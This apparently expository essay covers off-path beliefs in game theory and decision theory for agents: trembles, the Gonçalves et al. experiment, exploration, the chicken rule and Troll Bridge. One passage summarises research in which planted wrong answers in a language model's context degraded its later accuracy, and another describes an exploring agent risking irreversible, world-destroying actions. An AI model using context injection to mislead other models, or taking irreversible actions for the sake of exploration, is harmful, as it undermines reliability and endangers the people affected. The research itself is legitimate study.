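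1. Adding a move to a course of play never makes it more plausible.
2. A move that the strategies give positive probability leaves the plausibility unchanged, and any other move lowers it.
3. At each information set, the player gives positive probability to the most plausible courses of play that lead there, and to no others.

Bonanno defines a perfect Bayesian equilibrium as one that combines sequential rationality, such a ranking, and Bayes' rule applied within each level of the ranking. This is weaker than sequential equilibrium and permits the reversal that consistency forbids, in which Charles is sure of b although Bob was sure of a. Bonanno then proves that adding two conditions yields exactly the sequential equilibria. The first is that gaps in plausibility can be measured so that, when two courses of play reach nodes the mover can't tell apart, the gap between them stays the same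 after the same move follows both. The second is a similar condition on the relative probabilities of the two courses of play.

So we can do without the limit, but dropping it doesn't remove the freedom to choose, because someone who wants Bob to guess right can rank the right door above the left.

The ranking has a practical advantage because a computer can check it. In *Computing Perfect Bayesian Equilibria, with Application to Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis*, Konicki, Chakraborty and Wellman (2026) chose Bonanno's weaker definition for this reason, calling Kreps and Wilson's consistency unintuitive and hard to verify. They adapted a standard game-solving algorithm, counterfactual regret minimization, to update beliefs along with strategies. They proved that it works for two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss, and it performed well in experiments on other two-player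 games.

Bonanno has since objected to the assumption that trembles are independent, too. *Rational play in games* (Bonanno 2021) describes a game in which Ann and Bob each choose a or b without seeing the other's choice, and Charles moves only if at least one of them chose b. Everyone expects both to choose a. If each independently slips one time in a hundred, Charles gets to move with probability 0.0199, and both slip with probability 0.0001. When Charles gets to move, he should therefore think there is about a half a per cent chance that both chose b. This chance falls to zero as slips become rarer, so no independent trembles can make him believe, in the limit, that both chose b.

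Bonanno sees no compelling reason to forbid the belief, because some common factor that Charles can't observe may have led both of them to deviate. He also asks why a theory of rational choice should rest on mistakes. One answer is that trembles are only a device for producing beliefs, but then facts about how people make mistakes can't support the assumption that trembles are independent. If trembles represent real mistakes, independence is an empirical claim and may be false.

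### Choices that are best under every admissible belief

Milchtaich treats the arbitrary beliefs more strictly. When play reaches an unexpected information set, the player there considers every explanation with no superfluous deviations, meaning that play could not have reached that point if any one of the deviations were removed. A set of strategies is an agnostic sequential equilibrium if, at every information set, the player's plan is best under each of these explanations. Milchtaich proves that this is equivalent to being a sequential equilibrium under *every* consistent system of beliefs, whereas Kreps and Wilson require only one.

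In the two-door game, Ann may have deviated by going left or by going right, and either move would explain Bob's situation. Guessing "right" is a mistake if she went left, so the equilibrium in which she stays out fails the test. The equilibrium in which Ann goes left and Bob guesses "left" passes, because play reaches Bob's information set and Bayes' rule determines his belief.

In a larger example, a one-dollar bill is equally likely to be in a blue box or a yellow box. A seller knows which and names a price for the information. The buyer may open only one box and would get 50 cents on average by guessing, so the information is worth 50 cents to him. Yet any price from 0 to 50 cents can occur in a perfect Bayesian equilibrium. Suppose the buyer expects a price of 20 cents. If the seller asks for 40 instead, the buyer takes this as a sign that the bill is in the blue box, opens that box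 and pays nothing, so the seller keeps the price at 20.

The buyer could just as well have taken the odd price as a sign that the bill was in the yellow box. Opening the blue box would then get him nothing, while buying at 40 cents would leave him with 60. Under Milchtaich's approach he can't rule out buying at 40 cents, because no other response does at least as well under both beliefs. The same is true of every price below 50 cents, so at any of those prices the seller can hope for more, and 50 cents is the only seller payoff the theory can predict.

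A game may have no equilibrium that passes the stricter test. If Ann got 3 for staying out, she would stay out whatever Bob planned, but neither of his guesses would be best under both explanations, so the game would have no agnostic sequential equilibrium. Milchtaich deals with this problem by allowing solutions that leave some choices open. In this game, Ann stays out and Bob's choice is left open, which seems about right.

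His test also limits what a player may believe. Charles can't suspect both Ann and Bob of choosing b, because one deviation would have been enough to give him the move. The test therefore still rules out the explanation with a common cause.

### An agent that trembles over its own action

Trembles give every available action a defined value, including one that an agent is certain not to take, so they pass the first of the three tests for valuing impossible options. Whether the value is right depends on which trembles one chooses, as the agent with two hypotheses about its ten-dollar bills illustrates. Suppose we add a slip to the hypothesis it holds with 99 per cent probability, that it always takes the 5 and the bills are genuine, so that it takes the 10 with probability ε. The rival hypothesis, with random picks and fake tens, stays as it was. On taking the 10, it would then believe that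 the bills were genuine with probability

0.99ε / (0.99ε + 0.01 × 0.5)

When ε is one in a hundred, the probability that the bill is genuine is 0.66, so the 10 is worth about $6.60 to the agent, and the agent takes it. When ε is one in a thousand, the 10 is worth about $1.65, and the agent takes the 5. The probability that the bill is genuine goes to zero as ε does. In the entry game, any tremble, however small, was enough to show that the bad choice was bad, but here the agent makes the bad choice again once the tremble is small enough.

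This happens because the agent's chance of taking the 10 depends on whether the bills are genuine, which it can't see. Selten's trembles would not allow this. In a game tree, a chance move would decide whether the bills were genuine, and the agent would face both possibilities in one information set, so it would have to take the 10 with the same probability in each. Its slip would then be no evidence about the bills, just as Bob's slip was no evidence about Ann's move. The bills would still be 99 per cent likely to be genuine, so the 10 would be worth about $9.90 whatever the size of ε.

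Independence is harder to define when someone predicts the agent. Suppose an agent in Newcomb's problem intends to take both boxes, which is worth $11,000 on average, but might slip and take only the opaque one. If the predictor foresees intentions but not slips, the opaque box is almost certainly empty when the agent slips, and taking it alone is worth $10,000 on average. If she also foresees slips, with the same 99 per cent accuracy, taking it alone is worth $990,000. Both values stay the same however rare the slips become, so the limit of vanishing slips doesn't determine which one the agent should use.

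## What a deviation reveals about the player who made it

Selten's trembles are independent, so Bob learns nothing from one slip by Ann about whether she will slip again. But someone who chooses carelessly once may do so again, and a move that looks like a slip may be deliberate. If Bob treats Ann's first move as evidence about what kind of player she is, the probability q that he gives to her continuing again at node 3 can stay high no matter how rare such first moves are.

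### Unusual players and unusual payoffs

In 1982 the economists David Kreps, Paul Milgrom, John Roberts and Robert Wilson studied a prisoner's dilemma that two players repeat a known number of times. Under backward induction, both players defect in every round. They have no reason to cooperate in the last round, so cooperating in the round before can't earn them anything later, and so on back to the start. The economists added a small chance that one player simply plays tit for tat, which means cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move. They showed that in a long game, even players who care only about their own payoffs then cooperate in all but a limited number of rounds. A selfish player gains by acting like the cooperative type, because the first defection would reveal that the player is selfish.

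The same idea changes Bob's situation in the three-move centipede. Suppose that with probability r Ann is a player who always continues, and otherwise she is an ordinary player with the usual payoffs.

- If an ordinary Ann always stopped at node 1, only the unusual type would ever reach node 2. Bob would continue there, so an ordinary Ann would have done better to continue too.
- If an ordinary Ann always continued at node 1, her move would tell Bob nothing, and q would equal r. If r is below one third, he would stop, so she would have done better to stop first.

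In equilibrium she therefore continues some of the time, with a probability x that makes Bob indifferent:

q = r / (r + (1 - r) × x) = 1/3

Bob continues one time in three, which makes an ordinary Ann indifferent at node 1. When r is one in a hundred, she continues about 2 per cent of the time, and play reaches node 2 in 3 games out of 100. When r is one in a million, play reaches node 2 in 3 games out of a million, but q is still one third. In the limit, as r goes to zero, Ann always stops at once, and Bob would continue with probability one third if play reached node 2. Binmore used this equilibrium against backward induction. Independent trembles at each node rule it out.

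Drew Fudenberg, David Kreps and David Levine considered a related possibility in 1988, that a player's payoffs may differ from those in the tree. For example, if Ann cares about Bob enough to value each unit of his payoff half as much as one of her own, (2, 4) is worth 4 to her and (3, 1) only 3.5, so she would continue at node 3 without making a mistake. The three economists asked whether an equilibrium that a refinement such as Selten's rejects would also fail in every nearby game, meaning one that gives players a small chance of having different payoffs. Such an equilibrium often survives in some nearby games, so an analyst who is slightly unsure of the payoffs has less reason to reject it.

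Slips, unusual types and unusual payoffs can all be extremely unlikely beforehand. What Bob should believe at node 2 depends on which was most likely, and the theory doesn't determine that.

### An experiment with two boxes

Experiments with the centipede game are hard to interpret because many people continue, and they may do so out of generosity or to build a reputation. *Off-Path Beliefs* (Gonçalves, Kneeland and Ziegler, 2026) therefore removes the opponent and gives people choices so simple that any deviation is almost certainly a mistake.

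In one experiment, 225 people in the United Kingdom made choices and another 225 predicted them. A chooser saw a box with two balls, each marked with a sum of money, and picked one ball. The smaller sum was £0.45, £0.95 or £1.35, and the larger one exceeded it by £0.10, £0.60 or £1.20, giving nine different boxes. Each chooser went through all nine, then played 27 rounds in which they first picked one of two boxes and then picked a ball from it. At the end they received the money for one round drawn at random.

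In one round, for instance, Box 1 held £1.35 and £1.45, while Box 2 held £0.95 and £1.05. Picking Box 2 rules out the £1.45, so Gonçalves and colleagues count it as an off-path move. The player must then choose between £0.95 and £1.05. The same decision comes up elsewhere as a single box or after a correct first choice, so the experimenters can compare how people choose from the same box when they reach it in different ways.

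The predictors saw the same boxes. They first gave the probability that a chooser would pick each box. Then, for each box, they gave the probabilities of the two balls, supposing that the chooser had picked that box. They had to do this even for a box they thought nobody would pick. A payment rule gave them the best chance of a £3 bonus if they reported what they believed.

| | What choosers did | What predictors expected |
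|---|---|---|
| Took the smaller sum from a single box | 2.37% | 14.17% |
| Picked the wrong box in the first stage | 5.73% | 16.96% |
| Change in the error rate after the right box | -0.6 points | -1.4 points |
| Change in the error rate after the wrong box | +10.3 points | +4.3 points |

The last two rows are relative to single boxes. The small drop among choosers after a correct first move could be chance, but those who had just picked the wrong box took the smaller sum about 12.7 per cent of the time, more than five times the usual rate. In this experiment, then, a player who had just deviated was more likely to do so again.

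The later error rate also depended on how much the first mistake cost. It rose by a further 22.6 points for each extra pound the chooser gave up by picking the wrong box, and hardly rose at all after a first mistake that cost almost nothing. Predictors expected a rise of only 3.6 points per pound. But they overestimated the effect of the difference in value between the two balls in a box. Choosers made fewer mistakes when mistakes cost more, as Myerson's proper equilibrium assumes, but an extra pound of difference lowered the error rate by about 2 points, while predictors expected 10.

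### Why the first mistake predicts the second

Gonçalves and colleagues favour selection as the explanation, meaning that the people who end up in the wrong box are disproportionately careless. Most choosers never took the smaller sum, and a minority made most of the mistakes. Those who made more errors with single boxes also picked the wrong box more often (a correlation of 0.64) and made more errors in the second stage (0.71).

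One mistake can make another more likely even if each individual's mistakes are independent. Suppose one person in ten gets 15 per cent of choices wrong, and everyone else gets 1 per cent wrong. The overall error rate is 2.4 per cent. But a person who has just made a mistake belongs to the careless group with probability 0.625, so the chance of another mistake is nearly 10 per cent. Even if Selten's assumption is correct for each person, Bob can still learn from Ann's first mistake, because he doesn't know which group she belongs to.

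Gonçalves and colleagues fitted a more detailed model, in which each chooser has their own level of carelessness and is less likely to make a mistake when it would lose them more. The model predicts an error rate of 36 per cent after a wrong box, well above the actual rate. They attribute the overestimate to the small number of mistakes per person, which makes individual carelessness hard to estimate.

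Some choosers may also have picked the wrong box deliberately. Choosers made this mistake more often when the smaller sum in the wrong box exceeded the smaller sum in the right one, as if to guard against picking the wrong ball later. This precaution would make sense only for someone who expected to get the second choice wrong more than one time in six, and the error rate for any single box never exceeded 4.44 per cent. Still, someone who knew they were very careless might reasonably choose this way, much like the player in van Damme's example who passes the move to a steadier opponent.

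Predictors understood that a wrong box was a bad sign, but they made little use of that information. The researchers compared the change in each predictor's odds of an error with the change that the choosers' behaviour justified. On a logarithmic scale where 1 means full use of the information, predictors scored 0.107, or about one ninth. A rise in the chance of an error from 2.4 to 12.7 per cent multiplies the odds by about six, but someone who used a ninth of that information would multiply them by only about 1.2. Predictors made less use of bad news, scoring about 0.09 after the wrong box and 0.37 after the right one.

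(Predictors weren't too optimistic overall. They started from such a high estimate that their average forecast after a wrong box, about 18.5 per cent, was still above the truth. Their mistake was to think that the wrong box made less difference than it did.)

### People who had ruled the deviation out

Of the 225 predictors, 29 gave the wrong box a probability of zero in every round. Gonçalves and colleagues call them perfection believers. Each was then asked to suppose that a chooser had picked the wrong box. This put them in Bob's position at node 2, where Bayes' rule leaves the conditional probability undefined.

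The predictors who were most certain that the deviation wouldn't happen learned the least from it. On average they expected about half a per cent of errors from a single box, and their estimate was no higher after a wrong box. The estimate rose by 4.5 points among predictors who had given the wrong box a probability between 5 and 10 per cent, and by 7.8 points among those between 20 and 30 per cent, the largest rise of any group.

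The perfection believers therefore reason as Bob does in Selten's theory, treating a surprise as a slip that doesn't help predict the next move. This breaks no rule of probability, but their forecasts were wrong. The group is small, though, and some members may have typed in zeros without much thought. Predictors who took longer to answer generally expected more mistakes, which fits the researchers' suggestion that people first assume perfect behaviour and that imagining errors takes effort.

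### How much of this applies to Bob

If Ann's mistakes were like the choosers', Bob should usually still stop at node 2. Continuing is better for him only if q is above one third, and 12.7 per cent is well below that. The fitted line passes one third when the first mistake costs about £1.36, but mistakes that large were rare, so this part of the line is based on few cases.

The bigger problem is that the choosers had no opponent. Picking the wrong box could be a sign of carelessness, or at most caution, but not of generosity, and the choosers had nobody to impress. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma with a tit-for-tat type, selfish players cooperate because the other player will draw conclusions from what they do. An experiment with no audience can't measure how often people deviate for that reason, or how well others recognize the motive.

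Unlike Bob, the predictors imagined deviations without ever seeing one, and their payoff depended only on how accurate their forecast was. A player who sees an opponent make a baffling move with money at stake may think harder about it. Gonçalves and colleagues add that in richer games, the players and the analyst may disagree about which moves are deviations, because a player may have expected a different equilibrium.

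The experiment does show, more narrowly, that one person's mistakes at successive nodes are not independent from an observer's point of view, even when motives are about as plain as they can be.

### Mistakes by language-model agents

Evidence suggests that programs make mistakes in the same clustered way, which matters to an AI agent that plays against other AI agents. Most of this evidence comes from language models working through long tasks.

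*Capable but Unreliable* (2026) analyses 22 models that each attempted 108 tasks three times, using tools such as spreadsheets and online course systems. It works out the usual sequence of tool calls from successful runs by other families of models. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026), a review of this and similar studies, reports that when one call departed from the usual sequence, the next was 22.7 percentage points more likely to depart from it too, after adjusting for differences between models and tasks. The review also cites a finding that GPT-4's edits as a coding agent eventually succeeded 90.5 per cent of the time, but only 57.2 per cent of the time once an edit had failed.

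Wang and colleagues caution that some of these associations may reflect the difficulty of the task, which would be a selection effect like the one careless people produce. An edit is more likely to fail in a difficult file, and the next edit is then in the same file.

Selection can't explain the results of *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), because the researchers planted the errors themselves. They had models look up numbers and keep a running total, and put wrong answers into the record of the model's earlier turns. Accuracy on later turns fell. Performance improved when the model could see only its most recent turns, which contained fewer of its old mistakes. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), in its summary of this work, adds that larger models showed the effect too, but that it went away when models reasoned at length before answering. *Feedback That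 Backfires* (2026) describes a similar problem in small models that have just seen one of their tool calls fail. In many cases the most likely next call was the same one again, although it had never been the most likely call before the failure.

So a language model's first mistake can share a cause with the next one and also help cause it. The difference hardly matters to Bob, who only wants to predict Ann's next move, but it matters to an agent evaluating its own action. The agent should count later mistakes against the action only if the action would help cause them, because avoiding the action does nothing to prevent mistakes that merely share a cause with it.

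There is less evidence from games. *Instrumenting Failure* (Kingston, Singh and Blair, 2026) scored three small models at every decision in five games, including simplified forms of poker. To see how the models played at off-path nodes, the researchers opened some hands with scripted moves that an equilibrium player would almost never make. They could score nine combinations of model and game this way. The model was closer to the recommended play than a player choosing at random in three combinations and further away in three, and the result was unclear in the other three.

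Kingston and colleagues don't report whether a mistake at one node predicts a mistake at the next. They did find that in 10 of the 38 combinations of model, game and opponent where the recommended move varied, the model made the same move whatever its situation. A habit like that would produce errors at many nodes. But it was much less common when the models' outputs had a little randomness, so it partly reflects how the researchers ran them. The scripted openings could help show how much of the clustering of mistakes comes from selection. A model that leaves the equilibrium path by its own choice may have shown that it is careless, but a model that a script takes off the path has not, so researchers could compare the mistakes each makes afterwards.

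### An agent that reads its own action as a symptom

Bob is right to treat a strange move by Ann as a possible sign that something is wrong with her. Soares and Fallenstein describe what happens when an agent applies this reasoning to a move it is still considering. Their agent is almost certain to take the worse of two actions, and would take the better one only if cosmic rays had damaged its circuits. If it takes the better action, it must therefore be damaged, and it would pay a lot to be reset. Evidential decision theory may favour the worse action for this reason.

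To put numbers on this, suppose the agent is choosing between the five-dollar bill and the ten-dollar bill, both genuine, and expects to take the 5. There is one chance in a million that it is damaged. A damaged agent picks a bill at random and goes on to lose $100 through later errors. Only a damaged agent ever takes the 10, so the agent calculates:

value of the 10 = 10 - 100 = -$90

The 5 is worth almost exactly $5, because an agent that takes it is almost certainly healthy. The agent takes the 5.

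The agent should value taking the $10 at $10 minus a hundredth of a cent, which accounts for the one-in-a-million chance that it is damaged anyway. A cosmic ray can make the agent take the $10, but the agent's choice doesn't affect whether cosmic rays hit. Soares and Fallenstein call this kind of correlation spurious.

Making the damage rarer, as in Selten's method, doesn't change the value of the 10. If the probability of damage falls from one in a million to one in a billion, the agent takes the 10 a thousand times less often, but it is still damaged every time it does. The value is therefore -$90 at every step and in the limit.

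The result changes if the agent also has harmless slips, in which a healthy agent takes the 10 by accident.

| Chance of damage | Chance of a harmless slip | Chance of damage, given that it takes the 10 | Value of the 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | none | 1 | -$90 |
| 1 in a million | 1 in a million | 0.33 | -$23 |
| 1 in a million | 10 in a million | 0.048 | $5.24 |
| 1 in a million | 100 in a million | 0.005 | $9.50 |

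The agent prefers the 10 only if harmless slips are roughly ten times as common as damage. Dividing both chances by a thousand leaves the last two columns practically unchanged. As with Bob's belief in the two-door game, only the ratio of the chances matters in the limit, and the method of vanishing trembles doesn't determine that ratio.

The calculation also depends on what the agent expects to do. If there are no harmless slips and the agent expects to take the 10 instead, only a damaged agent would take the 5, so the 5 is worth $5 - $100 = -$95 and the 10 is worth almost exactly $10. With the same bills and the same risk of damage, the agent takes whichever bill it expected to take, so it fails the third test for valuing impossible options.

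Selten's independence requirement solved the earlier problem with the fake bills by making the agent equally likely to slip whether the bills were genuine or fake. Here it would make a damaged agent and a healthy one equally likely to take the 10, which is false, because part of what damage does is change how the agent chooses. A designer could still have the agent use made-up independent slips when it evaluates its options and realistic, correlated ones when it predicts its behaviour. That would give the right answer, but it amounts to deciding in advance that the action doesn't count as evidence of damage, which a causal model does directly.

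Once the agent has acted, it should use the correlated probabilities. If it finds that it took the 10 without deciding to, it should suspect that its hardware is damaged and perhaps ask for a reset. Anyone supervising it should suspect the same. This inference is sound for the same reason Bob's inference about Ann is. The action has already happened and needs an explanation, and damage is the most likely one.

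The harmless cases in the table don't have to be accidents either. A healthy agent that deliberately took the 10 once in every 10,000 choices would be in the bottom row, where the 10 looks like the better bill.

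## Deliberate exploration and rules against self-prediction

An agent that takes the ten-dollar bill once in every 10,000 choices is trembling on purpose. Designers of learning systems routinely build in such behaviour, which they call exploration. In the simplest version, ε-exploration, the agent usually takes the action that looks best but gives every action a probability of at least ε. The agent actually takes the other actions sometimes, so it learns what they lead to. Agents that reason by proof can instead follow a rule that they must take any action they have proved they won't take.

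### Why learners need to experiment

Suppose the entrant in the entry game stays out because it expects a fight, but the incumbent would accommodate. "Stay out, accommodate" is not a Nash equilibrium, because the entrant could earn 1 instead of 0 by entering. But it can last forever, since staying out is best given the entrant's belief, and nothing the entrant sees contradicts that belief. Drew Fudenberg and David Levine named this a self-confirming equilibrium in 1993. In such an equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best reply to its beliefs about the others, and those beliefs have to be right only about what the player observes. In games with three or more players, this can lead to outcomes that no Nash equilibrium has, because two players may hold different false beliefs about what a third would do.

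An agent on its own can get stuck in the same way. Suppose it can take a five or a ten every day, both genuine, and values a dollar tomorrow at 99 cents today. Then $5 a day for ever is worth $500 to it, and $10 a day is worth $1,000. It also fears, with probability h, that taking a ten even once would cost it $1,000 a day from then on, which is worth -$100,000. Trying the ten is therefore worth

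1,000 × (1 - h) - 100,000 × h = 1,000 - 101,000h

which is less than $500 if h is above about half a per cent. An agent with that much fear takes the five. Since a five pays $5 whether or not the fear is justified, h never changes, and the agent takes the five every day after that too.

Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter showed that this can happen even to AIXI, Hutter's mathematical ideal of an intelligent agent. AIXI considers every environment that a computer could simulate and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. But a program's length depends on the programming language. As *Musings on Exploration* explains the result, one can choose the language so that AIXI gives high probability to a world that sends it to hell for departing from some fixed list of actions. AIXI then follows the list, whatever actions it contains. Such starting beliefs are called a dogmatic prior.

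Exploration corrects such fears if they are false. An agent that takes the ten with probability ε each day will first take it after 1/ε days on average, and one harmless ten is enough to refute the fear. Exploration also helps the agent that thought it would take a ten only in a world of fake tens. If it chooses its trials at random, they are independent of whether the bills are genuine, as Selten's trembles would be. Randomized medical trials work for the same reason.

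### When one trial is too many

Sometimes the fear is justified. Abram Demski points out in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021) that an agent forced to explore would eventually press a button that destroys the world. If the agent has a one in a thousand chance of pressing the button each day, the chance that it still hasn't pressed it is 37 per cent after 1,000 days and about one in 22,000 after 10,000 days.

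Exploring less and less often doesn't solve the problem. If the agent presses the button with probability 1/2 on the first day, 1/3 on the second, 1/4 on the third and so on, the chance that it still hasn't pressed it after n days is 1/(n + 1), which goes to zero. If the probabilities fall faster, as in 1/4, 1/9, 1/16, ..., that chance never drops below one half. But if the button is harmless and useful, this faster schedule leaves an even chance that the agent will never learn that.

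Both Demski and *Musings on Exploration* would rather have the agent explore only when it expects the information to be worth the risk. That is sensible, but the agent that feared the tens decided the same way, and so does AIXI. *Musings on Exploration* accepts this and suggests that a young agent should leave the choice to a human when it suspects a trap. Later, the agent could rely on indirect evidence, as people can learn from smaller tests what a full nuclear arsenal would do. One reply to the essay adds a practical reason to explore at random, since working out exactly when a trial is worthwhile can take far more computing power than simpler methods do.

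### Environments that respond to the policy

A trial can also mislead when others know how the agent usually behaves. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a self-driving car that chooses at random each day between a careful and an aggressive style. If other drivers can't tell which kind of day it is, the experiment may favour careful driving. But once such cars are common and people know they are always careful, drivers cut them off more often, and careful driving becomes slower and less safe than in the experiment.

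Bell and colleagues model this by letting the reward depend on the agent's policy, meaning the probabilities with which it chooses its actions, as well as on the action itself. In their version of Newcomb's problem, an agent that takes one box with probability p faces these average rewards:

| | Reward |
|---|---|
| Taking one box | 10p |
| Taking both boxes | 5 + 10p |
| The policy as a whole | 5 + 5p |

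The best policy is to always take one box, which earns 10. But a learner that keeps trying both actions finds that taking both boxes earns 5 more, whatever p is. It therefore takes both boxes more and more often, until p falls to zero and it earns only 5.

The learners that Bell and colleagues study estimate each action's value and, in the long run, take only the actions with the highest estimates. If the estimates become accurate and the learner settles on a policy, that policy must be strongly ratifiable, meaning it takes only actions that are best when the environment is responding to that same policy. With standard learning methods, the estimates become accurate if the learner never stops exploring, rewards change smoothly with the policy, and the learner adjusts its estimates at suitable rates. In this version of Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes is the only strongly ratifiable policy.

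If a learner does not keep exploring, its estimates may be accurate only for the actions it keeps taking. Bell and colleagues show that those actions must all be equally good, but other actions can be better or worse. Always taking one box meets this condition, because there is only one action to compare. A learner that never finds out what it would gain by taking both boxes can therefore earn twice as much as one that does.

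The exploring learner reads its data correctly. If it nearly always takes one box, an occasional experiment with both does pay 15. It would be wrong only if it expected 15 from deciding to take both boxes from now on, which would pay 5. Exploration measures the effect of a unilateral deviation. Bell and colleagues note that if an opponent follows the same policy as the agent in a symmetric game, the ratifiable policies are exactly the Nash equilibrium ones. An exploring learner that plays the prisoner's dilemma against its own policy can therefore settle only on defection.

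An ε-exploring learner may not settle on any policy. In a problem called Death in Damascus, an agent chooses between two cities and gets 10 if it picks a different city from Death, who knows its policy. The best policy, and the only ratifiable one, is to choose each city with equal probability. An ε-exploring learner always favours one city, so it can't settle on that policy if it explores for ever. But in a variant where the best policy is to go to one of the cities two thirds of the time, simulated learners whose choices varied smoothly with their estimates reliably found that policy, as long as they reduced their randomness slowly enough.

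Other players may also mistake an experiment for hostility. In *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026), copies of a small language model played a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which each intended move had a 10 per cent chance of being reversed. In one game without messages, an agent defected in round 6 to "probe the opponent's strategy". The agents then retaliated out of step with each other, and by round 20 had fallen into mutual defection that lasted until the game ended at round 30. This is a single game, and the accidental reversals may have contributed. Agents with no special instructions were more forgiving when they could send messages, and their chance of returning to cooperation after mutual defection rose from 9 to 22 per cent.

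An environment could even be designed to respond differently to exploratory acts. Demski discusses an agent in Newcomb's problem that suspects the predictor fills the opaque box only when the agent takes just that box as an experiment. The agent finds the box full each time it experiments this way, but still expects it to be empty if it takes only that box for any other reason. Exploration cannot show whether the suspicion is right.

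### Playing chicken with the universe

An agent that reasons by proof can protect itself in another way. If it proves that it won't take some action, it takes that action. Agent theorists call this rule "playing chicken with the universe", or the chicken rule for short. For the five-and-ten problem, it looks like this:

```
A():   (the agent)
    if there is a proof that A() does not return 10, return 10
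    if there is a proof that A() does not return 5, return 5
    look for proofs of statements like "if A() = a then U() = x"
    return the action with the highest proved x
```

Like the algorithm that Soares and Fallenstein describe, this agent has to know whether a proof exists. Given that ability, the rule blocks the spurious proof:

1. Suppose the agent's proof system could prove "if the agent takes the 10, it gets 0".
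2. From the universe's code, the system can also prove "if the agent takes the 10, it gets 10".
3. The agent can't get both amounts, so together these prove that it doesn't take the 10.
4. The first line of the agent's code now makes it take the 10. The system can follow the code as well, so it proves that the agent does take the 10.
5. The system has contradicted itself. If its axioms are consistent, there can be no proof of the statement in step 1.

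The agent does find the correct proofs about both bills, and it takes the 10.

The chicken rule applies the idea of full support to proofs, because it keeps every action compatible with what the agent can prove. Unlike exploration, the rule never makes the agent press the world-destroying button if the axioms are consistent, because the agent then never finds a proof that triggers the rule.

Demski, in *Troll Bridge*, places the two devices on one scale:

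| Rule | When the agent takes the action |
|---|---|
| Chicken rule for proofs | if it proves that it won't |
| Chicken rule for probabilities | if it gives the action probability zero |
| ε-chicken | if it gives the action a probability below ε |
| ε-exploration | at random, with probability ε |

The first two rules are equivalent for an agent that gives probability zero to exactly the statements it can disprove. ε-chicken extends them to very unlikely actions, with which the agent probably has little experience. ε-exploration works similarly, but its randomness comes from outside the agent.

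### The troll under the bridge

Troll Bridge is also the name of the decision problem in Demski's post, which credits the results to Sam Eisenstat. An agent wants to cross a bridge, but a troll will blow it up if the agent crosses for a dumb reason, such as reasoning from inconsistent axioms. Crossing safely is worth 10, getting blown up is worth -10, and wading through a stream instead is worth 0.

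The agent looks for proofs of what each action would pay and takes the action with the highest proved payoff. It can easily prove that staying off the bridge pays 0. If it stays off in the case of a tie, its program comes down to this:

```
U():   (the universe)
    if A() = cross and the agent's axioms are inconsistent, return -10
    if A() = cross, return 10
    otherwise, return 0

A():   (the agent)
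    if there is a proof that "if A() = cross then U() = 10", cross
    otherwise, stay
```

The agent has an implicit chicken rule. If it proved that it wouldn't cross, it could also prove "if I cross, I get 10", which would be vacuously true, and so it would cross.

Let B be the statement "if the agent crosses, it gets -10". The agent can prove B as follows:

1. Suppose that B is provable, and suppose also that the agent crosses.
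2. The agent crosses only if there is a proof that crossing pays 10. So the system proves both that crossing pays 10 and that it pays -10, and therefore that the agent doesn't cross.
3. But the agent does cross, and the system can prove this too, by checking the proof that made it cross. The axioms are therefore inconsistent.
4. The troll blows up the bridge, and the agent gets -10.
5. So if B is provable, crossing does lead to -10, which means that B is true.
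6. Steps 1 to 5 use only the code of the two programs, so the system can reproduce them. By Löb's theorem, it can prove B.

If the axioms are consistent, there is then no proof that crossing pays 10, and the agent stays off the bridge.

The usual axioms of arithmetic are consistent, as far as anyone knows, so a program that crossed would get 10. The agent's value of -10 for crossing therefore fails the second test for valuing impossible options, even though the chicken rule has kept the agent from proving that it won't cross, as intended. The agent arrives at -10 because crossing is compatible with its axioms only on the assumption that they are inconsistent, and on that assumption the bridge does blow up. It treats crossing as a symptom of inconsistency, like the agent that would take the better action only if cosmic rays had damaged it.

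Demski objects to the agent's certainty that the bridge would blow up, but not to its decision to stay. An agent that acts only on proof can't prove that its own axioms are consistent, so it can't prove that the bridge is safe. When an agent uses probabilities, the same reasoning leads to a clear mistake.

In this version, the agent crosses if it gives crossing probability zero and stays if it gives staying probability zero. Otherwise it takes the action with the higher conditional expected payoff, and it stays if they are equal. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because it gave crossing probability zero. Suppose the agent can prove that crossing pays -10 but crosses anyway. Crossing can't have had the higher expected payoff, so the agent must have crossed because it gave crossing probability zero, and the bridge blows up. A proof that crossing pays -10 would therefore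 make the claim true, and by Löb's theorem such a proof exists.

An agent that weighed the risk would estimate the probability r that it would be crossing for a dumb reason. Crossing would be worth 10(1 - r) - 10r = 10 - 20r, so it would cross if r were below one half. Demski's agent is certain that crossing would give it -10, whatever r is, and it would still refuse to cross if the explosion lost it only a millionth of a point.

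Experience may not help either. Demski says, without giving the proof, that the result extends to agents based on logical induction, a method that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them as it computes. Such an agent might cross safely for a long time, collecting 10 per crossing, and then find the proof against crossing and stop.

### Objections to the troll

One reader of Demski's post thought the agent's reasoning was sane. The reader argued that if the agent crosses, it must have proved that crossing is a good idea, which amounts to proving its own consistency. Kurt Gödel proved that only an inconsistent system of this kind can do that, so the bridge would blow up. Demski accepts this description and agrees that the reasoning isn't obviously wrong. But he thinks one should work out what a move would lead to before deciding that only a fool would make it. A chess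 player who considers giving up the queen to force checkmate shouldn't reject the move on the grounds that only bad players give up their queens and a bad player would bungle the checkmate. Demski's reply is more convincing for the agent with probabilities, which could have crossed as a calculated risk.

Another reader objected that the proof depends on what the agent does by default. Demski answers that it would be worrying if an agent's good sense depended on such a detail, and that one can usually change the troll to suit the default. For example, if the agent with probabilities crosses in a tie, the troll can punish that too, and the proof still works.

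*Musings on Exploration* calls the problem unfair. For almost any learner that experiments, someone can design a troll that blows up the bridge whenever the learner crosses as an experiment. The essay argues that agents discover what causes what by experimenting, so we shouldn't expect good results from an agent whose experiments are sabotaged. Demski accepts this for ordinary learners that don't reason about proofs. But such a learner can still succeed if it starts out optimistic, because it then crosses by choice, the troll leaves the bridge intact, and the safe crossing confirms its optimism. The agents in his proofs, however, refuse to cross whatever they believed at the start.

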